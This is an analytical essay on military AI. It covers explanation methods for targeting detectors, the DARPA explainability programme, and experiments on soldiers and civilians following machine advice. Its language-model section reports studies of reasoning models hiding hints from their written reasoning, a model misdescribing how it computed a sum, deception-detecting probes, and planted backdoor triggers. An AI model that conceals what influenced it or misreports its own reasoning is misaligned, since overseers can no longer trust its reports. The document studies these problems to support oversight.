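A good list of limits is also useful to the enemy, who could learn from the card above to park in towns. Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, towards a force's own operators, from external transparency, towards other states and the public. She expects armed forces to be more willing to provide the internal kind, since details of how a system works can help someone interfere with it. Secrecy can also keep information from operators, if the full test report is classified above their clearance or the system belongs to an ally. A force could give them the rules without the figures. "Do not use in towns" reveals less than a table of error rates, but operators who have never seen the figures may be more tempted to make an exception.

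The list of untested conditions also includes only those that somebody thought of. Nobody would have written "vehicles under the new type of net" on the card before the enemy introduced the net. The hourly check might catch the problem, but only if the other sensor can detect vehicles through the net.

Finally, an accurate card may stay in a folder at headquarters, where operators don't see it. Crews rotate, the software changes, and a printed card for version 3.2 may stay on the wall after version 3.3 arrives. Even a current card may not change what people do under pressure, which experiments would have to test. Designers can avoid some of these problems by building the limits into the software, so that when the drone crosses into a town, the boxes disappear and the display shows why. The operator then doesn't have to remember the card, but the software has to recognise a town, even one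 destroyed by shelling.

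## What explanation methods can show about a model

An operator can learn from a card that 45 of every 100 boxes in towns were wrong, but not whether the box now on the screen is wrong. Explanation methods are meant to help the operator judge that box, for instance by showing which parts of the image mattered or which training images are most similar.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a detector has learned to recognise missile launchers by the deep tyre tracks around them, but its display highlights the launch tube. Analysts will find this convincing because they would look at the tube themselves, and they will have no warning that the detector might mark a tractor in a muddy field as a launcher. A faithful display would highlight the tracks, which would look odd to analysts but would be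 far more useful because it would alert them to this weakness.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it influenced the output. For each pixel, the simplest method calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score for "launcher" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then colours the pixels where the score would change fastest. Other methods modify this calculation. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. GradCAM uses a late layer of the network and produces a smooth blob. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, which produces crisp outlines.

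A heat map over an image of a vehicle shows the operator where the model found evidence for its label, but not what that evidence was. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a model classified a photograph of a dog. The heat map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" was very similar to the one for "transverse flute". Anyone who saw only the first would probably have concluded that the model could recognise a husky. A simple safeguard would be to also display the map for the second most likely label, so that the operator can see when the maps for "launcher" and "fuel tanker" look the same and therefore do not help in choosing between them.

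### Testing whether a heat map is faithful

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple test of whether a heat map reflects what a model has learned. Whatever a model has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Replacing the weights with random numbers erases what the model has learned, so a heat map that reflects it should change a lot. The researchers randomised the weights of image models layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps.

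Maps from the gradient and from GradCAM changed when the researchers randomised parts of the model. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with GradCAM, stayed almost the same however much of the model they randomised. In the Integrated Gradients map, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, no longer matched the original.

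In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained models on shuffled labels until the models had memorised them. These models could only guess on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of handwritten digits. The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, an image filter that traces outlines without any training. A map like this could clearly outline a launcher even if the model had learned nothing about launchers.

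*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome depends on the images used. In its experiments, models learned to label constructed pictures of several objects by only one of them. The maps highlighted the right object and differed from those of a random model, and guided backpropagation passed. An armed force should therefore run the test on its own detector and footage instead of banning a method because it failed elsewhere. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to models that draw boxes around objects. However, a method that passes on desert footage may fail on footage of a town. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, warn that the explainability of object detection often degrades when the data change.

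Passing the weight-randomisation test is also weak evidence that an explanation map is accurate. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image model designed to be interpretable, whose maps change considerably when its weights are randomised. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But the test only shows that the maps depend on the weights, and they could still highlight the wrong regions. If a map highlights a launch tube, a more direct test is to replace the tube with ordinary background and run the model again. If the score for "launcher" hardly changes, the map was wrong.

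### Shapley values

Software that ranks aircraft or people often works from a table of facts, called features, and a display can show how much each one contributed. The best-known tool for this is SHAP. It uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. With n features, the value for feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

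where the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary. This amounts to starting from the average output, fixing the features to their actual values one at a time, and noting how far the output moves when feature i's turn comes. The Shapley value is the average movement over all possible orders.

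*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example in which this misleads. The example's features are abstract, but suppose they describe an aircraft and the output is a threat score. If the aircraft's transponder answers, the score is 1. If it doesn't, the score is 7 for a low aircraft approaching, 4 for a low one flying away, and 0 for any aircraft at medium or high altitude.

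The aircraft on the screen is approaching at high altitude and its transponder is replying, so it scores 1. While the transponder keeps replying, changing the aircraft's heading or altitude cannot change that score. The average score over all twelve combinations is 1.42, and the transponder's contribution is calculated as follows.

| Order in which the features are fixed | Movement at the transponder's turn |
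|---|---|
| Transponder first (two orders) | −0.42 in each |
| Heading, transponder, altitude | −0.67 |
| Altitude, transponder, heading | +0.50 |
| Transponder last (two orders) | +0.50 in each |

These movements add up to zero, so the transponder, the only feature that matters for this aircraft, gets a Shapley value of 0. Heading gets 0.08 and altitude gets −0.50. An operator would see a long bar for altitude and none for the transponder, and might stop caring whether the aircraft answers. If the aircraft then stopped answering and descended, its score would jump to 7.

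SHAP's arithmetic is correct, since the three values add up to −0.42, which is exactly how far this aircraft's score lies below the average. But operators usually want to know what would change the score, which is a different question. Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing v with a logic-based version that depends on which features guarantee the output once they are fixed. In this example, fixing the transponder alone guarantees it. Létoffé and colleagues chose the example to expose the flaw, so it can't show how often SHAP misleads people in practice.

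*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result. It covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and which treat a feature separately when the model does. For neural networks of reasonable complexity, nobody can rely on these contributions to predict better than random guessing whether changing a feature would raise or lower the output. This is a worst-case result, and the contributions may be informative for a particular model, but the paper also reports failures in experiments on eight data sets. It proposes changing the feature and running the model again instead. A button for "what if the transponder stops answering?" would give the operator a correct answer to that question, but someone would still have to think of asking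 it.

### Similar training examples

Before a neural network labels an image, it turns the image into a long list of numbers. Software can search the training set for images with similar lists and display them with their labels. If the network flags a vehicle as a launcher and the closest matches are three confirmed launchers filmed from the same angle, the operator can compare the vehicle with them. If the closest matches are two fuel tankers and a blurred lorry labelled "launcher", the operator has good reason to doubt the flag.

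DAIS reports that users preferred explanation by example for images, audio and sensor data, and LIME for text. LIME varies an input and fits a simple model to the results to find out which words mattered. These preferences don't show that the explanations improve users' decisions.

Showing operators the training images most similar to a new image can mislead them because there is always a closest match, even for a vehicle unlike anything in the training set. The display should therefore show how close the match is. Two images may also count as similar because they share a background. Some units may not have clearance to see the training images.

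Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare selected examples that would best teach a user why an algorithm had diagnosed pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that the radiologists in the study could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition. They had apparently learned a good deal about the algorithm, but to catch its errors they would also have needed to know when its answer was wrong.

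### Models simple enough to read

The threat score above needs no explanation method, since an operator can read its rules in ten seconds and see how the transponder affects the score. Developers can sometimes build the whole model this way, as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a scoring sheet.

Many developers expect to lose accuracy if they use a model that people can understand. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe an apparent tension in which the most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain. They call their graph of this tension notional, so it shows an expectation rather than measurements. Rudin has long argued that the trade-off is often a myth when the data are tables of meaningful facts. Drone footage is harder because nobody can write a short rule about millions of pixels. One compromise is to use a neural network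 to detect parts, such as a tube or eight wheels, and a readable rule to combine them. The operator can then check the image for the tube, but the network that detects tubes is still as hard to understand.

A rule can be easy to read and still be bad, like the rule on the Vincennes that classified every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy."

### Uncertainty estimates

Developers can estimate uncertainty by training several models on the same data and measuring how often they disagree. This works badly when all the models have learned the same mistake. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, studied a method that draws a whole data set as a map. Each point is an image, and dark blue areas are certain, light blue areas are uncertain, and white areas have no data. The method marks an image as uncertain if the model is unsure about it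 or if a small alteration to the image could easily fool the model. An operator might want another sensor in the first case and suspect deception in the second, so a military version would need to show which reason applies.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right label. Suppose testers want sets that contain the right label 90% of the time, and have 99 labelled images that the model has never seen. For each image, they calculate a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right label. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, which might be 0.8. For each new image, the software then lists every label with a strangeness of 0.8 or less, meaning those with at least 20% confidence. The operator might see "launcher or fuel tanker" instead of "launcher, 60%".

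The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right label) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate that the testers accept, here 10%. The proof is short. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its strangeness is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the cut-off, and the set includes the right label. The model doesn't have to be any good. A poor one just produces long lists.

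The proof fails if the new image comes from somewhere else. Suppose the 99 images show the desert, and in a town the model gives the right label at least 20% confidence only 60% of the time. The lists then contain the right label 60% of the time, while the screen still shows 90%. The lists may not get longer to warn the operator. If the model labels a fuel tanker seen from above as a launcher with 90% confidence, as in the earlier example, the operator sees a list containing only that wrong label. Testers could recalibrate with labelled images from the town, if they had any.

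Even without any shift, the guarantee is only an average. If 2% of objects are launchers, the sets could omit the right label for every launcher and still be right 98% of the time overall. Testers can calibrate launchers separately, but a 90% guarantee then requires at least nine labelled launchers, and many more to keep the sets small. Sets with a single label can also be wrong more often than the guarantee suggests. If 100 of 1,000 sets are wrong, and all 100 are among 700 sets with a single label, those single labels are right only 86% of the time.

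### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded much of the early work on these methods. According to XAITK, DARPA conceived its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built models and displays, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results.

The programme was meant for end users. Gunning and Aha describe an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from software and has to reject false alarms, and an operator who must decide which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. DARPA wanted such people to know when a system would succeed or fail and why it had produced an output. Its teams modified neural networks to generate explanations, built more readable models, and inferred simpler approximations of existing models by experimenting on them from outside.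 An approximation is risky for operators because it may differ from the real model in the very cases where they need help, the unusual ones. One team, led by Charles River Analytics, removed concepts from a model's input and recorded how the output changed, which is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues later recommended.

Several of the results Turek lists are useful mainly to developers. A technique from Berkeley compared the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the model had used in training, and corrected some of the model's mistakes. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. A tool from Carnegie Mellon helped people find hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in a model, and in September 2020 a person using it did better than automated systems alone.

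The programme's user studies had about 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of them unsupervised. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes the intended product as a portfolio of methods that gives future developers a range of design options. Such a portfolio is valuable, but it does not directly help the analyst who has to deal with false alarms.

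### Language models

The programme ended before chatbots came into wide use, and chatbots raise a problem that heat maps don't. An officer can ask a language model why it recommends the northern bridge and get a fluent explanation. The model produces this explanation as it produces any other text, one word or part of a word at a time. The explanation may be a good argument for the bridge without being a record of how the model chose it.

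Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning affects the answer, because the model uses it as input for what follows, but it may omit something important. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so thorough-looking reasoning is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

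Those models are now old, and newer ones may disclose more. But the set-up is fairly close to staff work. If the officer's request mentions that the general likes the northern bridge, the model might recommend it and give only reasons about terrain. The officer can check for this by deleting the remark and asking again several times. Developers also monitor written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which can be useful even when the reasoning is incomplete.

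Evidence about how a model computes its answers has to come from its internal numbers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also from 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced which features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced which others. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". Such an intervention provides much stronger evidence than a label someone has attached to a pattern.

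The same study shows that a model's account of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation it used. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers also found features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones and normally stop the model from answering questions about unfamiliar ones. Some invented answers seem to occur when a name is familiar enough to switch off this refusal but the model has little other information about it. A system might one day use such features to warn operators about invented facts.

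For now, the method is too slow and inconsistent for an operations room. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding even a short prompt could take hours, and a summary of forty intelligence reports involves thousands of words. Asking the model to examine itself is also unreliable. In another experiment that Lindsey published in 2025, researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal numbers and asked the model whether it detected anything. The best model identified the concept about 20% of the time.

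A probe, which is a small classifier trained to recognise one property from a model's internal numbers, is faster. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, a probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers, though they didn't consider this a robust defence. A deception probe would also be of limited use for intelligence summaries, where an officer mostly has to worry about mistakes. Probes also require access to the model's internal numbers, which suppliers of closed models don't normally give customers.

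### Who should use explanations?

Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that explanations are far more useful to designers and troubleshooters than to the people who use a system in combat. He first sets aside many existing autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, because they contain no AI that needs explaining. A soldier has to know when such a weapon will work and when it won't. Other weapons may contain opaque models but run without supervision, so nobody could read an explanation during the mission. A list of possible explanations prepared beforehand would either be too long to use or leave out the situation that arises.

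That leaves systems in which a person can intervene, including decision support. Wood argues that a short explanation of their output may omit the factor that causes the error, while a full one takes too long to read and may require an engineer's training. He accepts that designers may solve this, but he also worries that good explanations could make things worse. Commanders might conclude that anyone with general training can operate any system that explains itself, or treat explainability as a formality before deployment. Operators would then get less practice with the particular system and be less able to recognise a suspect explanation.

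Wood instead proposes treating operators like the handlers of military dogs. A handler can't read the dog's mind but has trained with the dog for so long that its behaviour is largely predictable. An animal psychologist may know more about why dogs act as they do and still predict this one less well. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, but that a written description would not help a stranger much.

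The comparison assumes that operators get the sort of feedback that handlers do. A handler sees within seconds whether the dog has found anything, but a targeting analyst often can't, and a supplier may replace the model within months. Wood also cites the Vincennes as a failure of teamwork, not of understanding the system. Teamwork certainly failed, but the trouble with the range gate suggests that understanding did too. Wood warns that explanations could lead armed forces to cut training, but has no evidence that this has happened.

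Lindelauf and Meerveld, who work on data science for the Dutch armed forces, want black-box systems opened to inspection. Their article works as a reply to Wood, though they don't address Wood. They argue that suppliers often keep their methods secret to protect a commercial advantage, while armed forces need to know what happens inside a system to use it safely and lawfully. They suggest that suppliers could keep a system closed to the market but let trusted government partners audit it under contract. They also want armed forces to work out what kind of explanation an operator or commander can understand in a given operation, and to teach people at every level enough about AI to judge a system's limits.

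The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Wood wants troubleshooters to have explanations, and the people who would audit a supplier's code are much like them. Lindelauf and Meerveld doubt that explanations stay reliable when conditions change. The two sides still disagree about how much to show the operator. In the tyre-track example, a tester with a week to work could use heat maps to suspect that the model relies on the tracks, confirm it by editing the tracks out of some images, and add "often marks tractors in mud" to the operator's card. The operator would benefit from the explanation without seeing a heat map. Wood's objections are weaker against an explanation that the operator can check on the spot. For example, an arrow might point to a supposed launch tube that the operator can see, on a closer look, is a drainpipe on a lorry.

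## Experiments on following machine advice about targets

Four main studies have tested whether people follow a machine's advice about who or what to attack. In one experiment, people gave up about two-thirds of the answers that the machine contradicted. In another, they seemed to ignore its advice. These results conflict less than they seem to, because only some participants had a way to notice how often the advice was wrong. In all four studies it was right only about half the time, so nobody could gain by following it blindly.

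### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 American undergraduates to control a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 trials, a student saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. The student then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol, and said which symbol it had had and how confident they were. A life-size robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed. The student then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

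The robot couldn't process such images, but the researchers had scripted it to say that it could, though it might make mistakes. It disagreed with the student in half the trials, regardless of the student's answer. Students never found out which of their answers were right.

Participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy in those trials fell to 53.8%. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer. Their decisions to fire or withdraw followed the same pattern, and the robot's physical presence made no difference.

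A second experiment, with 423 American adults online, produced a larger effect. Participants reversed 67.3% of the answers that the robot contradicted, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. Accuracy could fall this far because the robot disagreed at random. Participants' first answers were right in about 65% of the trials in which it disagreed, so its advice in those trials was right only about 35% of the time. Across the three designs tested, participants reversed 67.9% of contradicted answers with a talking humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine that had no face, and 65.1% with a machine that showed its verdict in a text box, which is the design that most military software resembles.

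The falls in accuracy apply only to trials in which the robot disagreed. Across all trials in the first experiment, accuracy fell from 72% to about 63%.

### Was it unreasonable to defer?

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the term fits. But participants knew far less about the robot's reliability than the researchers did.

When two independent sources disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one is right, and it makes sense to follow the more reliable one. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. People also deferred mostly when they were unsure. In the first experiment, students' average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 49 for the answers they gave up and 66 for those they kept when the robot disagreed. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the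 students', reversing 58.3% of the contradicted answers would have raised the students' accuracy from 72% to about 83%.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred that the robot was faulty, since it disagreed with them half the time. That would have been difficult. If p is the person's accuracy, r is the robot's, and their errors are independent, the two disagree with probability

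p(1 − r) + r(1 − p).

If either the student or the robot is guessing, they will disagree half the time on average. A student who felt that they were guessing would therefore expect even a perfect robot to disagree with them half the time. A student who somehow knew that their own accuracy was 72% could not have learned much about the robot in 12 trials either, because a robot that was right 90% of the time would still disagree with them six or more times in about one session out of six.

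The warning that the robot was fallible didn't help much, because it would be true of a robot that was right 60% or 99% of the time. Participants needed an error rate, or at least a few trials with feedback so they could estimate one.

Firing the missile is harder to defend than changing the identification. After people reversed an answer to match the robot's, their average confidence was only 48 in the first experiment and 54 in the second. The scale doesn't measure probability exactly, but both figures are far below the 91% threshold calculated earlier for a strike in which a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. However, participants could not act on their doubts by waiting or asking for another sensor, and the researchers told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. They did show some reluctance to kill, since they changed "ally" to "enemy" less readily than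 "enemy" to "ally".

In the second experiment, people's accuracy fell to 41.3%, below the 45% or so expected if they had picked which answers to reverse at random. Yet in the paper's statistical model, they were more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones. Both results can hold only if first answers were more accurate than usual in the trials where the robot disagreed.

Holbrook and colleagues accept that their task didn't resemble real targeting and wasn't particularly stressful, and that they should repeat it with soldiers, police or medics.

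### How knowledge of AI affects reliance

A much larger study used a task that people could partly check for themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants told friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then judged ten more in seven or ten seconds each, with parts of the aircraft obscured. After most of their first answers, they received advice that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The survey described each adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was randomly right or wrong, regardless of the description.

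Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured each person's background in AI with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, the predicted chance that someone would change an answer after advice from the algorithm was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% around the middle of the index, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They liken this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

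This curve measures how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to do so, so someone who changed only 16% of their answers might have been rejecting bad advice or ignoring good advice. The high-scoring end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was around 0.9, and only 25 people got both quiz questions about AI completely right.

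Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence about accuracy among people who had done badly during practice. Of the changes of answer that either corrected a mistake or introduced one, the share that were corrections rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that people with more AI background were better at telling right advice from wrong, although it leaves out everyone who kept their first answer.

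Participants averaged 2.65 right answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so many had good reason to doubt themselves. Those who got none right later changed more than 25% of their answers after advice from the algorithm, while those with a perfect score changed 18%. As in the robot experiments, people relied more on the machine when they had less confidence in themselves.

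The description of the adviser also mattered, mostly to people who already trusted AI more than average. They changed their answers considerably more often when the survey said that the algorithm had undergone extensive testing. This made little difference to people with less trust in AI, so documentation may not persuade the operators who are most likely to reject a good system.

### West Point cadets and civilians

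In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper reports that cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. It also gives predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Both pairs of rates describe the same behaviour, but as a share of different totals.

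The denominators for the first pair of figures are 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians. According to the paper, these are the trials in the five easier rounds where the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer. But they appear to be all the easier trials with advice from the algorithm. Each participant received the algorithm's advice in about 44% of the five easier rounds, which makes roughly 520 trials for 236 cadets. A count of only the contradictions should be far smaller, because the advice must often have matched the first answer.

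The second pair of percentages comes from a statistical model that uses only trials with wrong advice. These are about half of all trials, so the percentages roughly double. They are more useful because they measure how often wrong advice misleads someone who receives it.

Even this slightly understates the risk, because wrong advice can't mislead someone who has already made the same mistake. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice contradicted a right answer in about 199 trials for the cadets and 414 for the civilians. Cadets gave up their right answer in 20 of these trials, or 10%, and civilians in 143, or 35%.

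A more serious problem is that the paper's figures for algorithm aversion seem to include people who agreed with the algorithm from the start. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. But only about half of the trials gave correct advice, so these figures would otherwise mean that both groups rejected roughly 90% of it, which is less likely. If a cadet correctly identifies an enemy aircraft, the algorithm also calls it an enemy, and the cadet keeps the same answer, the paper seems to count this as aversion.

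Cadets received correct advice in about 258 trials, and the paper counts 229 of these as aversion. If 77% of their first answers were correct, the advice already matched those answers in about 199 trials. Excluding these as a rough correction leaves roughly 30 rejections in about 59 trials where the advice differed from the first answer.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, out of all easier trials with the algorithm's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
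| Followed wrong advice, out of trials with wrong advice (model's prediction) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Gave up a right answer when wrong advice contradicted it (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |
| "Aversion" as reported, out of all easier trials with the algorithm's advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Kept a wrong answer when right advice contradicted it (rough estimate) | 51% | 80% |

The rough estimates depend heavily on the cadets' scores in practice, which had no time limit. If only 60% of their first answers were correct under time pressure, the cadets rejected about 72% of the correct advice that contradicted those answers, not 51%. The researchers could settle this by reporting the first answers.

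Until they do, two of the paper's conclusions are in doubt: that people reject right advice much more often than they follow wrong advice, and that whatever makes cadets less prone to automation bias does not reduce algorithm aversion. The cadets may well have been less prone to both than the civilians. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would show less algorithm aversion, but they thought the difference in automation bias could go either way and tested both possibilities. The finding that cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice is more secure, because they did better by every measure.

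### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' results, but say they can't prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The researchers argue that this gap doesn't matter, because the aircraft task is the same and doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. But people's experience of AI changed a great deal between the surveys, and the researchers accept that some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background must come from this. A group of American university students surveyed in 2025 would have been a better comparison than young people from nine countries surveyed in 2022.

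The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. The groups still differ in following wrong advice after the model adjusts for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. But AI background doesn't predict who follows wrong advice in the same model. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, the index doesn't capture it. They may instead have tried harder. They took the survey for bonus points in a course, and their academy's theme that year was humans and machines in war. Of those invited, 55% did not complete the survey.

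The experiment also did not test training, since nobody compared cadets before and after a course. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) therefore overstates the result. Horowitz told the outlet that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", although he thinks it is a model for the future. A sergeant who has used the same targeting software for six months might do better or worse than a cadet.

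Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be if the description indicated greater accuracy, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others.

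### Labels that made no detectable difference

Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra found trainee officers who didn't seem to respond to a machine at all. They ran a pilot study in 2023 and a more controlled follow-up in August and September 2024. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the follow-up.

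Eighty-one trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy each operated a simulated remote-controlled gun that protected soldiers 500 metres away. They watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger appeared and eventually produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or a phone. Some clips had labels, which could be right or wrong, imitating those of Athena AI, a commercial system that puts boxes round objects and names them. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot if the stranger produced a weapon and to hold fire otherwise.

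The first 54 trainees saw clear video, and the labels had no statistically significant effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they showed 27 other trainees a darker, blurred version. Again they found no significant effect.

| Labels in the clip | Correct decisions, clear video | Correct decisions, blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78.6% | 69.4% |
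| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The paper describes these figures as covering one of its two sets of clips, but their averages match the rates it gives for both sets together. In the blurred video, trainees did best when the labels were wrong, almost certainly by chance.

The study is too small to show that labels have no effect. The 54 trainees made 648 decisions, or about 216 for each type of label, so the difference between any two types has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points, or about 12 points in the blurred video. The study could easily have missed an effect of five points, which would matter a great deal in a war. An effect as large as the 18-point drop in the first robot experiment would probably have shown up, at least in the clear video.

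The average may also hide an effect in the clips where trainees most needed help. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that the trainees hesitated to shoot, but estimates from their model suggest the opposite. For clear video with wrong labels, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when a man in military clothing had a rifle and only 32% when he had a camera. The camera had an unusual shape, and most trainees evidently took it for a weapon. A correct label might have kept them from shooting the man. The published model estimates one average effect of labels for each set of clips and doesn't test whether labels mattered more when the object was a camera. Camera clips were about a quarter of the total, so if correct labels improved decisions by 11 points in those clips and nowhere else, the improvement over all clips would be less than three points, about the same as the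 improvement with clear video.

Trainees said that wrong labels had negatively affected their decisions in 45.2% of cases in the blurred video, compared with 34.2% in the clear video. They remained confident in most of their decisions, including the wrong ones. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, discuss what the same experiments mean for the ethics of military AI. Optimists expect AI to reduce civilian casualties, and pessimists expect soldiers to hand over their moral judgement to it. Dobos and colleagues point out that both assume soldiers will pay attention to the machine. They suggest that under-reliance may be a real problem too, and offer two explanations: they had warned the trainees that labels could be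 wrong, and people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar technology.

The warning can't be the whole explanation, because people in the American experiments were also warned about the robot and most followed it anyway. It probably mattered more that the Australian trainees could see the mistakes. The labels seem to have been wrong about as often as they were right, so ignoring them was good judgement, not under-reliance. To find out whether trainees would also ignore a useful system, the researchers would have to make most of the labels right. They recommend a similar test, with labels that are right 80% of the time and perhaps a confidence figure on the screen.

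### Why the results differ

| | Robot and drone | Aircraft, public | Aircraft, West Point | Remote-controlled gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, then 423 adults | About 9,000 adults | 236 cadets | 81 trainee officers |
| Could they check the advice? | Only against their memory | Yes, in the easier rounds | Yes, in the easier rounds | Usually, by watching the clip |
| Feedback | None | In practice only | In practice only | None, but many wrong labels were visible |
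| What made an answer right | The symbol shown earlier | The shape of the aircraft | The shape of the aircraft | The researchers' reading of the rules for opening fire |

The robot experiments and the Australian ones differ most in whether people could check the advice. Once the symbol had disappeared, nothing in the photograph showed whether the robot was right, whereas an Australian trainee could look at the object in the man's hand. The participants also differed, but these experiments don't establish whether military training protects people from bad advice. No study gave soldiers and civilians the same task at the same time, and the Australian experiments had no civilian comparison group.

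Every task had a right answer, which matters less for these results but limits what they can show about law and ethics. The answer was least clear-cut in the Australian clips, where the rules required trainees to identify hostile intent in an area where civilians also carried weapons. Some trainees objected that they couldn't tell whose side the people in the clips were on. In a real operation, two competent officers might disagree about the same footage.

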